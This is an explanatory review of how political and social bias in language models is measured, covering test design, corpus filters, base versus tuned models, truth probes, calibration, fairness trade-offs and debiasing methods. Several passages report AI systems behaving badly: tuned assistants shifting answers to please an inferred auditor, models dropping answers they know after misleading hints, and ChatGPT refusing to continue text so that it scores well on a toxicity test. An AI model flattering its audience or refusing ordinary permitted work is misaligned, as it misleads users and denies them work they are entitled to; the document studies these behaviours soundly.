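| Schaul, 2026 | Answer a policy question in 30 words | A reporter | 80% left-leaning only | 40% left-leaning only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | Write Swedish texts about a proposal | Gemini | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals | Mostly one-sided support on 50 of 107 |

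Much of the contradiction arises because the tests use different tasks. Suppose a model always answers "abolish it" when asked about the death penalty, but writes equally good essays for and against it on request. It would get a perfect score for even-handedness on Anthropic's test and count as completely one-sided on the Post's. Both results would be correct, because they describe different behaviours. The Post's result is more relevant to a voter asking for advice, and Anthropic's is more relevant to a student practising for a debate.

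Many older studies used political questionnaires, which force a model to choose from a list of responses. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) objects that people don't normally talk to chatbots this way. He combined questionnaires with three other methods, including a comparison of the models' language with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and still found a left-leaning tendency in most systems. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this result is harder to attribute to a flaw in any one of them.

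The models also change between tests. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the version in the Swedish study are different products, and so are Grok 4 and Grok 4.3. Instructions matter too. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which includes guidance on even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves with their own models, because a slanted model may not detect its own slant. His research with Westwood and Grimmer found that models' ratings of political bias often differed from those of the American public. Anthropic partly addressed this concern by having GPT-5 regrade a sample of the answers. GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

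Models can agree and still be wrong, though, just as two kitchen scales can both read 20 grams too high. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, so model judges may well share some errors. The graders' disagreements can also be informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest gap between the two graders to Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair shows bias depends on whether one thinks an evasive answer can be neutral.

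Some headline figures are hard to interpret because they combine several faults. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many were biased.

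### One country's range of opinion as the reference

Critics can object that these tests measure distance from the middle of one country's politics at one moment. OpenAI took many of its topics from the main American parties' platforms, and Anthropic acknowledges focusing on current American debates. The Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, yet in Britain both Labour and the Conservatives have long supported a tax-funded health service. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic's training, which encourages respect for "traditional values and institutions", is really meant to align Claude with current American political demands.

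Stray replies that his method doesn't assume a left and a right. Anyone can identify the sides of a local dispute, survey them and find the answer both sides consider fair. The Swedish study shows that changing the reference is practical, since its authors replaced two American parties with eight Swedish ones. They note that in a similar American study every model was closer to the Democrats, and suggest that this is partly because Sweden is generally further to the left. The same answer could then be slanted in Ohio and moderate in Stockholm. People who hold the degrees view can accept this, because they claim only that a model is more or less neutral by a stated test. But they have to give up on a model that is neutral everywhere, and a company with users in both places has to decide whether to give them the same answer.

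Surveying a different country doesn't help if the whole range of opinion is badly wrong. In the United States of the 1850s, an answer about slavery that won equal approval from its defenders and opponents would have had to treat slaveholding as a respectable option. A survey of voters would also have excluded enslaved people. Rejecting that answer requires a moral standard other than approval, which no better survey could supply. Supporters of the degrees view should probably concede this and treat neutrality as one aim among several. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post much the same: "Neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about."

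### Balance on settled questions

Balance can also make a model less accurate. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer. But in the Post's test two years later, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, namely that it could strengthen the economy. That answer helped Gemini earn the best score for balance. The Decoder objects that some of the test's right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could earn credit for balance by casting doubt on either.

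Fisher and colleagues found the same problem when they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they judged a model should simply answer. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time. This cautious behaviour would have scored highly on a measure that counted only viewpoints.

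Hall replies that neutrality is appropriate when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values, but that a model should state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is "enormously difficult", and asks companies to publish how their models do it. He regarded the questions in his own study as having no clear right answer, so the slant people saw probably did not come only from a dislike of facts.

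A supporter of maximum equal approval can add that an answer may fairly describe a view without endorsing it. A chatbot could explain why some parents believe that vaccines cause autism, then say that large studies have found no link. Some of those parents might call that fair. But suppose only 30% of them do, along with 95% of everyone else, while 60% of each group approves of a vague answer that leaves the matter open. The rule would choose the vague answer because it reaches 60% approval in both groups, while the first answer reaches only 30% in one of them.

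To avoid this result, somebody has to decide beforehand that the evidence has settled the question and take it out of the survey. OpenAI and Anthropic already make exceptions of this kind. OpenAI asks for balanced coverage only among "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives only where consensus is lacking. Two graders who agreed on how to measure balance could still give the same answer opposite marks if one thought the question was open and the other thought it was settled.

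## What models hold before they are tuned

If removing a company's preferences leaves a neutral model, the base model is the obvious candidate, because nobody has yet rewarded it for preferring some answers to others. Its developers have already chosen its corpus, but that doesn't necessarily make it biased, since a filter that removed only spam and errors would hardly count as a slant. Whether the base model is neutral depends on what filters remove in practice and how base models behave after training on what is left.

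### What filters remove from the corpus

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an English corpus of 365 million web documents. C4's makers had deleted every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. This step removed about 30 million documents that had passed the other filters. The removed documents were longer than average, making up 8% of the documents but 21% of the text.

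The makers wanted to remove offensive language. But when Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into groups by vocabulary, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a sample of deleted documents containing the word "gay" and judged 36% of them to be neither offensive nor sexual.

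They then used a program to estimate which variety of English each document used, and found that the word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The program had learned these varieties from tweets, so it may have treated some of the banned words as signs of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, the list clearly removed a lot of text that nobody had meant to exclude.

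The developers of GPT-3 used a subtler filter. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and kept the pages that looked more like the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices, for example, was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made more difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher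 than pieces about food.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether accuracy could justify the filter's preference for educated prose. They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated for reliability, and found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable outlets. The filter selected text that read like professional writing, whether or not it was true.

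Developers of open corpora now publish much more about their filters, but the filters still depend on examples and lists that someone chose. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web domains and a list of words that the developers chose and weighted by severity. Olmo 3's quality filter was trained partly on chatbot conversations, so earlier tuned models had some influence on which text entered the next base model's corpus.

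### The politics of an open corpus

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measures the political leaning of the text that remains after this selection. The researchers drew random samples from the training text of three families of open models and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. About 94% of the documents from Olmo 3's pretraining text were labelled neither. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were more common, and the imbalance was much larger in the post-training text.

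| Olmo 3 training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Selected text for the end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers to imitate | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already labelled, the models missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Developers' filtering also doesn't seem to have caused the imbalance, since the two corpora that Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated had ratios of 2.27 and 2.55, both higher than Olmo 3's.

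Whether 1.77 to 1 is a bias depends on what it is compared with. The shares are unequal, but the ratio may be close to that in what people who write English web pages publish. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the composition of their corpora, and don't argue for equal shares.

### Asking base models for their opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared base and tuned models directly by giving them the same survey. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups of Americans. The base models, from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, were closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to people who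 were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the company's base models, so tuning does not always cause this shift.

This seems to support the removal view, since the base models look more like ordinary Americans. But the measure of similarity favours models that are unsure. For each question it is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers, in order from one extreme to the other, and W is how far one would have to move probability along that order to turn the model's distribution into the group's. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four answers. A model that knows nothing and gives each answer 25% scores 0.83. A model that always chooses the most popular answer scores only 0.67.

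The real scores have a similar pattern. OpenAI's base model davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for every ideological group, while its tuned descendant text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Santurkar and colleagues found that the tuned model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, so some of the drop in similarity came from overconfidence rather than a political shift. A political shift probably contributed too, because similarity fell by 0.11 for very conservative people but by only 0.05 for liberals.

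Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and five base models. The chatbots scored left of centre on most of the questionnaires, as deployed assistants often have in later tests. The base models scored very close to the centre, as one would expect if post-training had added the slant.

However, the base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of a program that answered at random. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Even the usable ones were hard to interpret. Rozado used another model to classify which option each reply indicated, and its classifications matched his 93% of the time for chatbots but only 56% of the time for base models. He calls the results for the base models inconclusive.

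Different patterns of answers can produce a score in the centre. Suppose a questionnaire has 20 questions, and each answer counts as −1 for the left, +1 for the right or 0 for neither. Someone with no strong opinions scores about zero. Someone with ten firmly left-wing opinions and ten firmly right-wing ones also scores zero, as does, on average, someone who chooses between left and right by flipping a coin. Most people would call only the first a moderate. Rozado thinks the base models scored in the centre because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out.

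The same results therefore fit two explanations, because a model that can't answer a questionnaire can't show a political slant on it. Post-training may add the slant, or it may make the model coherent enough for a slant from the corpus to show up in its answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), whose findings are compatible with both explanations, describes a left-libertarian tendency among models that respond to political statements reliably, and does not treat it as a stable preference of every model.

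Questionnaires pose a different problem for tuned models, whose answers can change with who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six assistants gave more right-leaning answers when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, and that rightward shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones. A plain questionnaire might itself suggest that a certain kind of person is asking, such as an academic researcher. If so, part of the gap between a base model and its tuned version comes from the tuned version adapting to its audience.

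### One base model and its tuned version

*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's base Llama-3.1-8B model with its tuned version on 12 established scales of political attitudes, and reports that the tuned version was 11% more liberal on average. The study compared only one pair of models, and the average does not show how erratic the base model was.

On Pew's scale, the base model gave the most liberal response to all ten items. It also strongly agreed with every item on a sexism scale, including the claim that women seek power by getting control over men, and scored 68 out of 72 for right-wing authoritarianism. Few people would combine these views. A tendency to agree with any statement might explain some of the answers.

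The average also depends heavily on two scales. The tuned version moved 95% of the way across the sexism scale and 43% of the way across the authoritarianism scale, both in the liberal direction. Leaving out the sexism scale reduces the average shift from 11% to about 3%, and leaving out both makes the tuned version about 1% more conservative. The data show an important change, in that tuning made this model reject sexist and authoritarian statements it had previously accepted, but they don't show a general move to the left.

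(Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had affected their answers, and got the same figure of 11%. A chatbot has no record of its own training to consult, as the researchers acknowledge, so the match is probably a coincidence.)

Researchers can make base models answer more coherently by showing them some completed survey questions first. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) applied this method to three pairs of base and tuned models, using seven political questions. Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the questions, but it reversed the bias on several. Two Llama models, for example, switched sides on stay-at-home parenting. Averaging over all the questions would partly hide such reversals.

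### Measuring familiarity instead of opinion

Another approach doesn't require the model to answer anything. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict texts by different political parties. Their main measure is perplexity:

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

Here P(t) is the probability the model gives to text t, and L is the text's length in tokens. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. Base models are built to assign such probabilities, so the method suits them much better than a questionnaire.

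Lerner and Yvon tested five pairs of base and tuned models on party programmes and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. In ten languages, they ranked five families of parties by how well a model predicted their programmes, with 4 points for the best and 0 for the worst. Social democratic parties averaged 3.3 points with the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 3.1 with the tuned version. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged 0.4 with the base version and 0.6 with the tuned one. On speeches from the European Parliament, the base and tuned versions' perplexities for the different parties correlated at about 0.99.

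Tuning clearly left this pattern almost unchanged, but it is less clear what the pattern means. Lerner and Yvon think a fair model should predict every party's texts equally well, but a model may predict a text well because its phrases are common, not because the model favours its views. In the European Parliament, the models predicted texts from the large centre-right and centre-left groups about equally well, and both much better than those from the centrist liberals. This looks more like familiarity with big mainstream parties than support for the left. It still matters in practice, because the models also tended to translate the less familiar parties' speeches less well.

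### Following a trait through training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points during its training, so researchers can see when a trait appears. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 of these copies. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no overall preference.

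One small Olmo 2 model was most neutral about stereotypes before training. Its preference for them rose steeply during roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while it was learning to predict ordinary text, and then hardly changed, even during post-training. Pairs whose stereotyped wording was more common in the corpus also tended to produce a stronger preference, a relationship that was absent before training.

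Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. Removing Reddit brought the models' gender scores closer to 50% on two tests, but moved their race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score raised bias on one of the tests by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Selecting text evidently affects what a base model learns, but developers can't yet predict which biases a given filter will reduce.

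*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. The researchers swapped the tuning data between models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining still had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data.

Political stances are less fixed. Ceron and colleagues asked models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, rewording each statement and its instructions in 72 ways to reduce the effect of any one phrasing. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same directions as its tuned versions, for instance towards a larger welfare state and against restrictive migration policy, but its leanings were weaker and were not statistically significant in two of the eight policy areas. Across those areas, the model's stances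 correlated with those in the training text at 0.92 for the main pretraining corpus and 0.96 for the example answers used in tuning.

These correlations rest on only eight data points each and don't show that the text caused the stances. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. Still, Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that post-training probably strengthened a political leaning Olmo 3 already had, rather than creating one.

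In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models and repeatedly tested them on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. They tuned the models on two sets of example answers, one from real conversations with a chatbot and the other machine-written for everyday tasks. On immigration, the conversations made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral stance, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. The machine-written answers barely affected the same model's neutrality but made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

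Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the conversations had this effect because the chatbot in them, GPT-3.5, often declined to take sides. Their model therefore probably learned its neutral manner from another company's tuned product. Removing this training to get a more neutral model would instead produce one that took sides more often.

Later preference training usually changed these models' stances less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues say the effect was smaller because the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference pairs tend to express similar values. When they built pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training could change the models' stances.

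Some biases do begin with tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer they know when the prompt contains a misleading hint. The Olmo 2 base model did so in 5.3% of cases, and the rate rose to 57.7% after it was trained to imitate example answers. The evidence comes from one family of models, and a base model may ignore hints partly because it makes less use of instructions in general. Even so, this is the best example here of a bias that training added.

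The content of the tuning data matters more than the name of the training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that one Olmo model began to favour harmless options during preference training, while a sister model went through the same stages and never did. The first model's preference pairs compared chat replies, while the second's compared the quality of reasoning.

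The effect of going back to the base model depends on the bias. It would remove most of Olmo 2's tendency to follow misleading hints, but almost none of its stereotypes. It would weaken Olmo 3's political leanings without reversing them. No earlier version is neutral in all these respects.

### Whether a model keeps a separate record of the truth

A more promising place to look for a neutral core is inside the model. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers represents the sentence as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some property from this list:

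p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible lists, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the probe on 80% of a set of true and false statements and test it on the rest. Accuracy tends to be highest in the model's middle layers. If a probe correctly classifies a statement as false while the model asserts it, the model may contain an accurate record that it was trained to override.

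Collin Burns and colleagues gave this idea much of its appeal in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises the probe if the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation don't add up to one. The second penalises it for calling both 50% likely. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers, as one would hope of a record that is independent of the model's output.

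Things other than truth can also be consistent under negation. If Alice thinks a film is good, she also rejects the claim that it is bad, so her opinions satisfy both terms of the formula whether or not she is right. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), and proved that a probe for an arbitrary yes-or-no feature can satisfy the formula perfectly. When they inserted a character's opinion into the prompts, the method could pick up that opinion instead of the truth. A probe that found the opinion of a typical Wikipedia editor would be even harder to distinguish from one that found the truth, because the editor would usually be right.

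Labelled examples help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes trained on one kind of factual statement also work on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a program that uses only the wording of each statement. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the probes classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the program scored 49%, about the same as guessing. Wording can't explain this difference, and the result is good evidence that the models represent something general about truth.

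In the same comparison, probes trained only on "larger than" statements failed clearly on "smaller than" statements, with an accuracy of 7% in one model and 55% in a bigger one. Random guessing would score about 50%. The probe that scored 7% seems to have learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which gives the right answer for every "larger than" statement and the wrong one for every "smaller than" statement.

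Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a similar problem with negation, where probes trained on plain statements failed on versions containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of the model it describes, a probe that was almost perfect on plain facts got their negations almost exactly backwards, but the same kind of probe handled negations well in the middle layers. A natural explanation is that the early layers encode whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, and the later ones represent the meaning of the whole sentence. Failure on negation is therefore a good reason to distrust a particular probe, but it doesn't show that models have no representation of truth.

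*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a precise account of another way the choice of examples can mislead researchers. Suppose a model is told to answer every yes-or-no question incorrectly, and it complies. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, its answer is always 1 minus the true one. A probe can then fit the examples perfectly by tracking either the truth or the prescribed answer, and the examples can't show which. Such a probe may fail later even though a better probe could still find the truth in the model. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents the facts, and success is also weak evidence that it represents them independently of everything else.

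Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models trained only to predict text come to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A page that gets one capital city right will probably get the next one right too, so a model can predict the text better by tracking how reliable the page has been. They built a very small model that first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. Larger pretrained models showed evidence of the same pattern.

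If this explanation is right, it supports the removal view but also limits it. Training would push base models to learn the difference between true and false, even from a corpus full of errors. But they would learn it from which statements tend to appear together. If otherwise reliable pages all repeat the same mistake, a model would presumably represent the mistake as true. The evidence is also strongest for simple claims about cities, numbers and translations, where everybody agrees on the labels. Nobody can train or check a probe in the same way on whether a tax is fair, and even a perfect probe wouldn't show which true statements to choose.

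### Confidence before and after tuning

Base models have the advantage of better calibration, which researchers can measure without a probe. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it.

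On this measure, the earlier version represented its own uncertainty more accurately. Post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and a model can get more reward by nearly always giving the preferred answer than by matching its probabilities to the evidence. The near-certainty that Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003's opinions may have a similar cause.

The information isn't necessarily lost, though. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic largely restored a tuned model's calibration by adjusting a single number, the temperature T. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With their value of T = 2.5, a model that is 99% sure of one of two answers becomes 86% sure. A developer can therefore correct much of the overconfidence and still keep the tuned model.

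Good calibration on exam questions also depends on training text in which most of the answers are right. On TruthfulQA's questions, which target popular misconceptions, a model that closely matches its training text would be about as confident in a misconception as the people who wrote the text.

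## What is left after a bias is removed

No version of a model is neutral in every respect, so developers usually correct one bias at a time and then measure whether it is gone. The result depends heavily on the measure. When the bias is unfair treatment of groups, researchers have proved mathematically that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so a system that passes one will usually fail another.

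### Why fairness measures conflict

The proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

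Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from one American county, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. She showed that when the rates differ like this, a test whose labels are equally reliable for both groups must make unequal errors. Her argument rests on one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

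- p, the prevalence, is the share of a group who really have the property the test is looking for.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the test's alarms that are right.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the test misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the test wrongly flags.

The equation follows from counting. The test correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the people who have the property, and for each correct flag it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities and p together gives the false flags as a share of everyone tested. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of people without the property who are wrongly flagged.

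Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank has two groups of 2,000 borrowers. The model flags 70% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the borrowers it flags do default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 700 | 280 |
| All the model's alarms | 875 | 350 |
| False alarms | 175 | 70 |
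| Borrowers who will repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of those who will repay but get flagged | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The model's alarms are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and it misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet it is four times as likely to wrongly flag a reliable borrower in group A as one in group B. The bank could equalise these rates by letting the model wrongly flag 17.5% of reliable borrowers in group B too (280 people). But if the model still caught only 280 defaulters there, half its alarms about group B would be wrong. Borrowers in group B could then fairly complain that the bank was turning them down on weaker evidence.

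Chouldechova also worked out that when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their error rates. If a court added 24 months to every high-risk defendant's sentence and made errors at the rates in the table, people in group A who would never have reoffended would serve about three months longer, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

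Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- If the system gives some people a score of 30%, about 30% of them have the property, in each group separately.
- People without the property get the same average score in both groups.
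- People with the property get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same prevalence or the system predicts perfectly. They can nearly hold only when one of these two cases nearly holds. The proof applies to any scores, whether people or computers produce them. The equation gives the same two exceptions. If p is the same in both groups, equally reliable alarms and equal miss rates produce equal false positive rates. If the alarms are never wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

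The measured prevalence of reoffending may itself be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, so if police arrest members of one group more readily, part of the difference between groups comes from policing. Better records might then reduce the conflict, but they would remove it only if the true rates were equal.

Better predictions also help. If 90% of the bank's alarms were correct instead of 80%, and the model still found 70% of the defaulters, it would wrongly flag 7.8% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 1.9% in group B. The gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to 6, and both groups would be better off. The proof therefore only partly supports the replacement view. When groups differ and prediction is imperfect, a developer has to choose which inequality to accept, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one. But a more accurate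 model can reduce one inequality without increasing another.

### Telling a smaller bias from a better score

When a model improves on the developer's chosen measure, the correction may only have hidden the bias, which still affects other measures. It may also have replaced the bias with a different one, or reduced it on other tests too, with few side effects. A better score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and sometimes the improvement has little to do with bias.

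Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five techniques on GPT-2 and three other early language models. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a model several ways to complete a sentence such as "our housekeeper is", including "Mexican", "American" and "computer". As with the sentence pairs that Yahia and colleagues used, a score of 50% means no overall preference for the stereotype, so a model that chose at random would count as perfectly unbiased. StereoSet therefore also measures how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to a nonsensical one.

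That second check mattered because better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. Meade and colleagues conclude that this makes it difficult to know whether a technique has worked. The models' performance on separate language-understanding tasks hardly changed. The same technique could also improve a model's score on one bias test and worsen it on another. For example, the researchers gave BERT, an early model, extra training on text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Its gender score on StereoSet improved slightly, from 60.3% to 59.6%, but its average bias on a test of word associations rose from 0.62 to 0.72, where zero means no bias.

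A technique can also lower a bias score for reasons its designers didn't intend. *Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) examines Self-Debiasing, a method that first tells a model that the following text contains, for instance, rude or disrespectful language. The method then identifies the words the model favours under that description and makes them less likely in the real output. If this works because of the description, describing the text as polite should have the opposite effect, and replacing the description with random letters should have no effect.

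Morabito and colleagues ran these variations on GPT-2, using 1,200 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automated tool rated the output for six traits, including threats and profanity.

| Description used by the method | Average rate of the six traits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 22.2% | – |
| Rude, hateful or threatening text, as intended | 9.7% | 56.2% |
| Polite, loving or helpful text | 13.0% | 41.6% |
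| Random letters | 15.8% | 28.8% |
| Blank | 19.0% | 14.5% |

The intended description worked best, so the words did matter. But random letters produced about half as much improvement, and the opposite description about three quarters as much. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than the stated definition of toxicity, perhaps from the way the method disturbs the model's usual word choices. A developer who adopted a different definition couldn't rely on the method to apply it.

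A simpler technique passed the same test. When Morabito and colleagues told GPT-3 to be positive, polite and respectful, the average rate fell from 11.9% to 7.2%. When they told it to be rude and hateful, the rate rose to 32.6%. With random letters, it was slightly higher than with no instruction. The technique failed on GPT-2, probably because that model couldn't interpret the instruction well enough. In early trials, ChatGPT kept refusing to continue the text. A refusal would get an excellent score for avoiding toxicity but would be useless to someone who wanted the text finished.

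### Biases that stayed out of sight

The classic case of a hidden bias comes from word embeddings, which are older and simpler than today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. In this embedding, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

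Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction, g, that captured most of the difference in gender. They then removed the part of each neutral word w that lay along it:

w_new = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The top of the fraction removes the gender component, and dividing by the bottom restores the list to its standard length. A further step then makes each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

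To remove gender bias from a word embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues had to decide which words should be neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words that properly have a gender, such as "brother", then trained a program that expanded the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases. They treated the rest as neutral, and they call the choice of words subjective. They also acknowledge that the link between programmers and men might be a useful statistic for some purposes, but recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality". A neutral word, in their definition, is equally distant from "he" and "she", so their standard is an ideal rather than the actual makeup of the workforce.

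The correction to the word embedding worked, by the measures used to test it. The embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before the change and with "physician" afterwards. Of its top 150 analogies between "she" and "he", 19% were judged stereotyped by most raters before the change and 6% afterwards. It still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer, and its scores on standard tests of quality barely changed.

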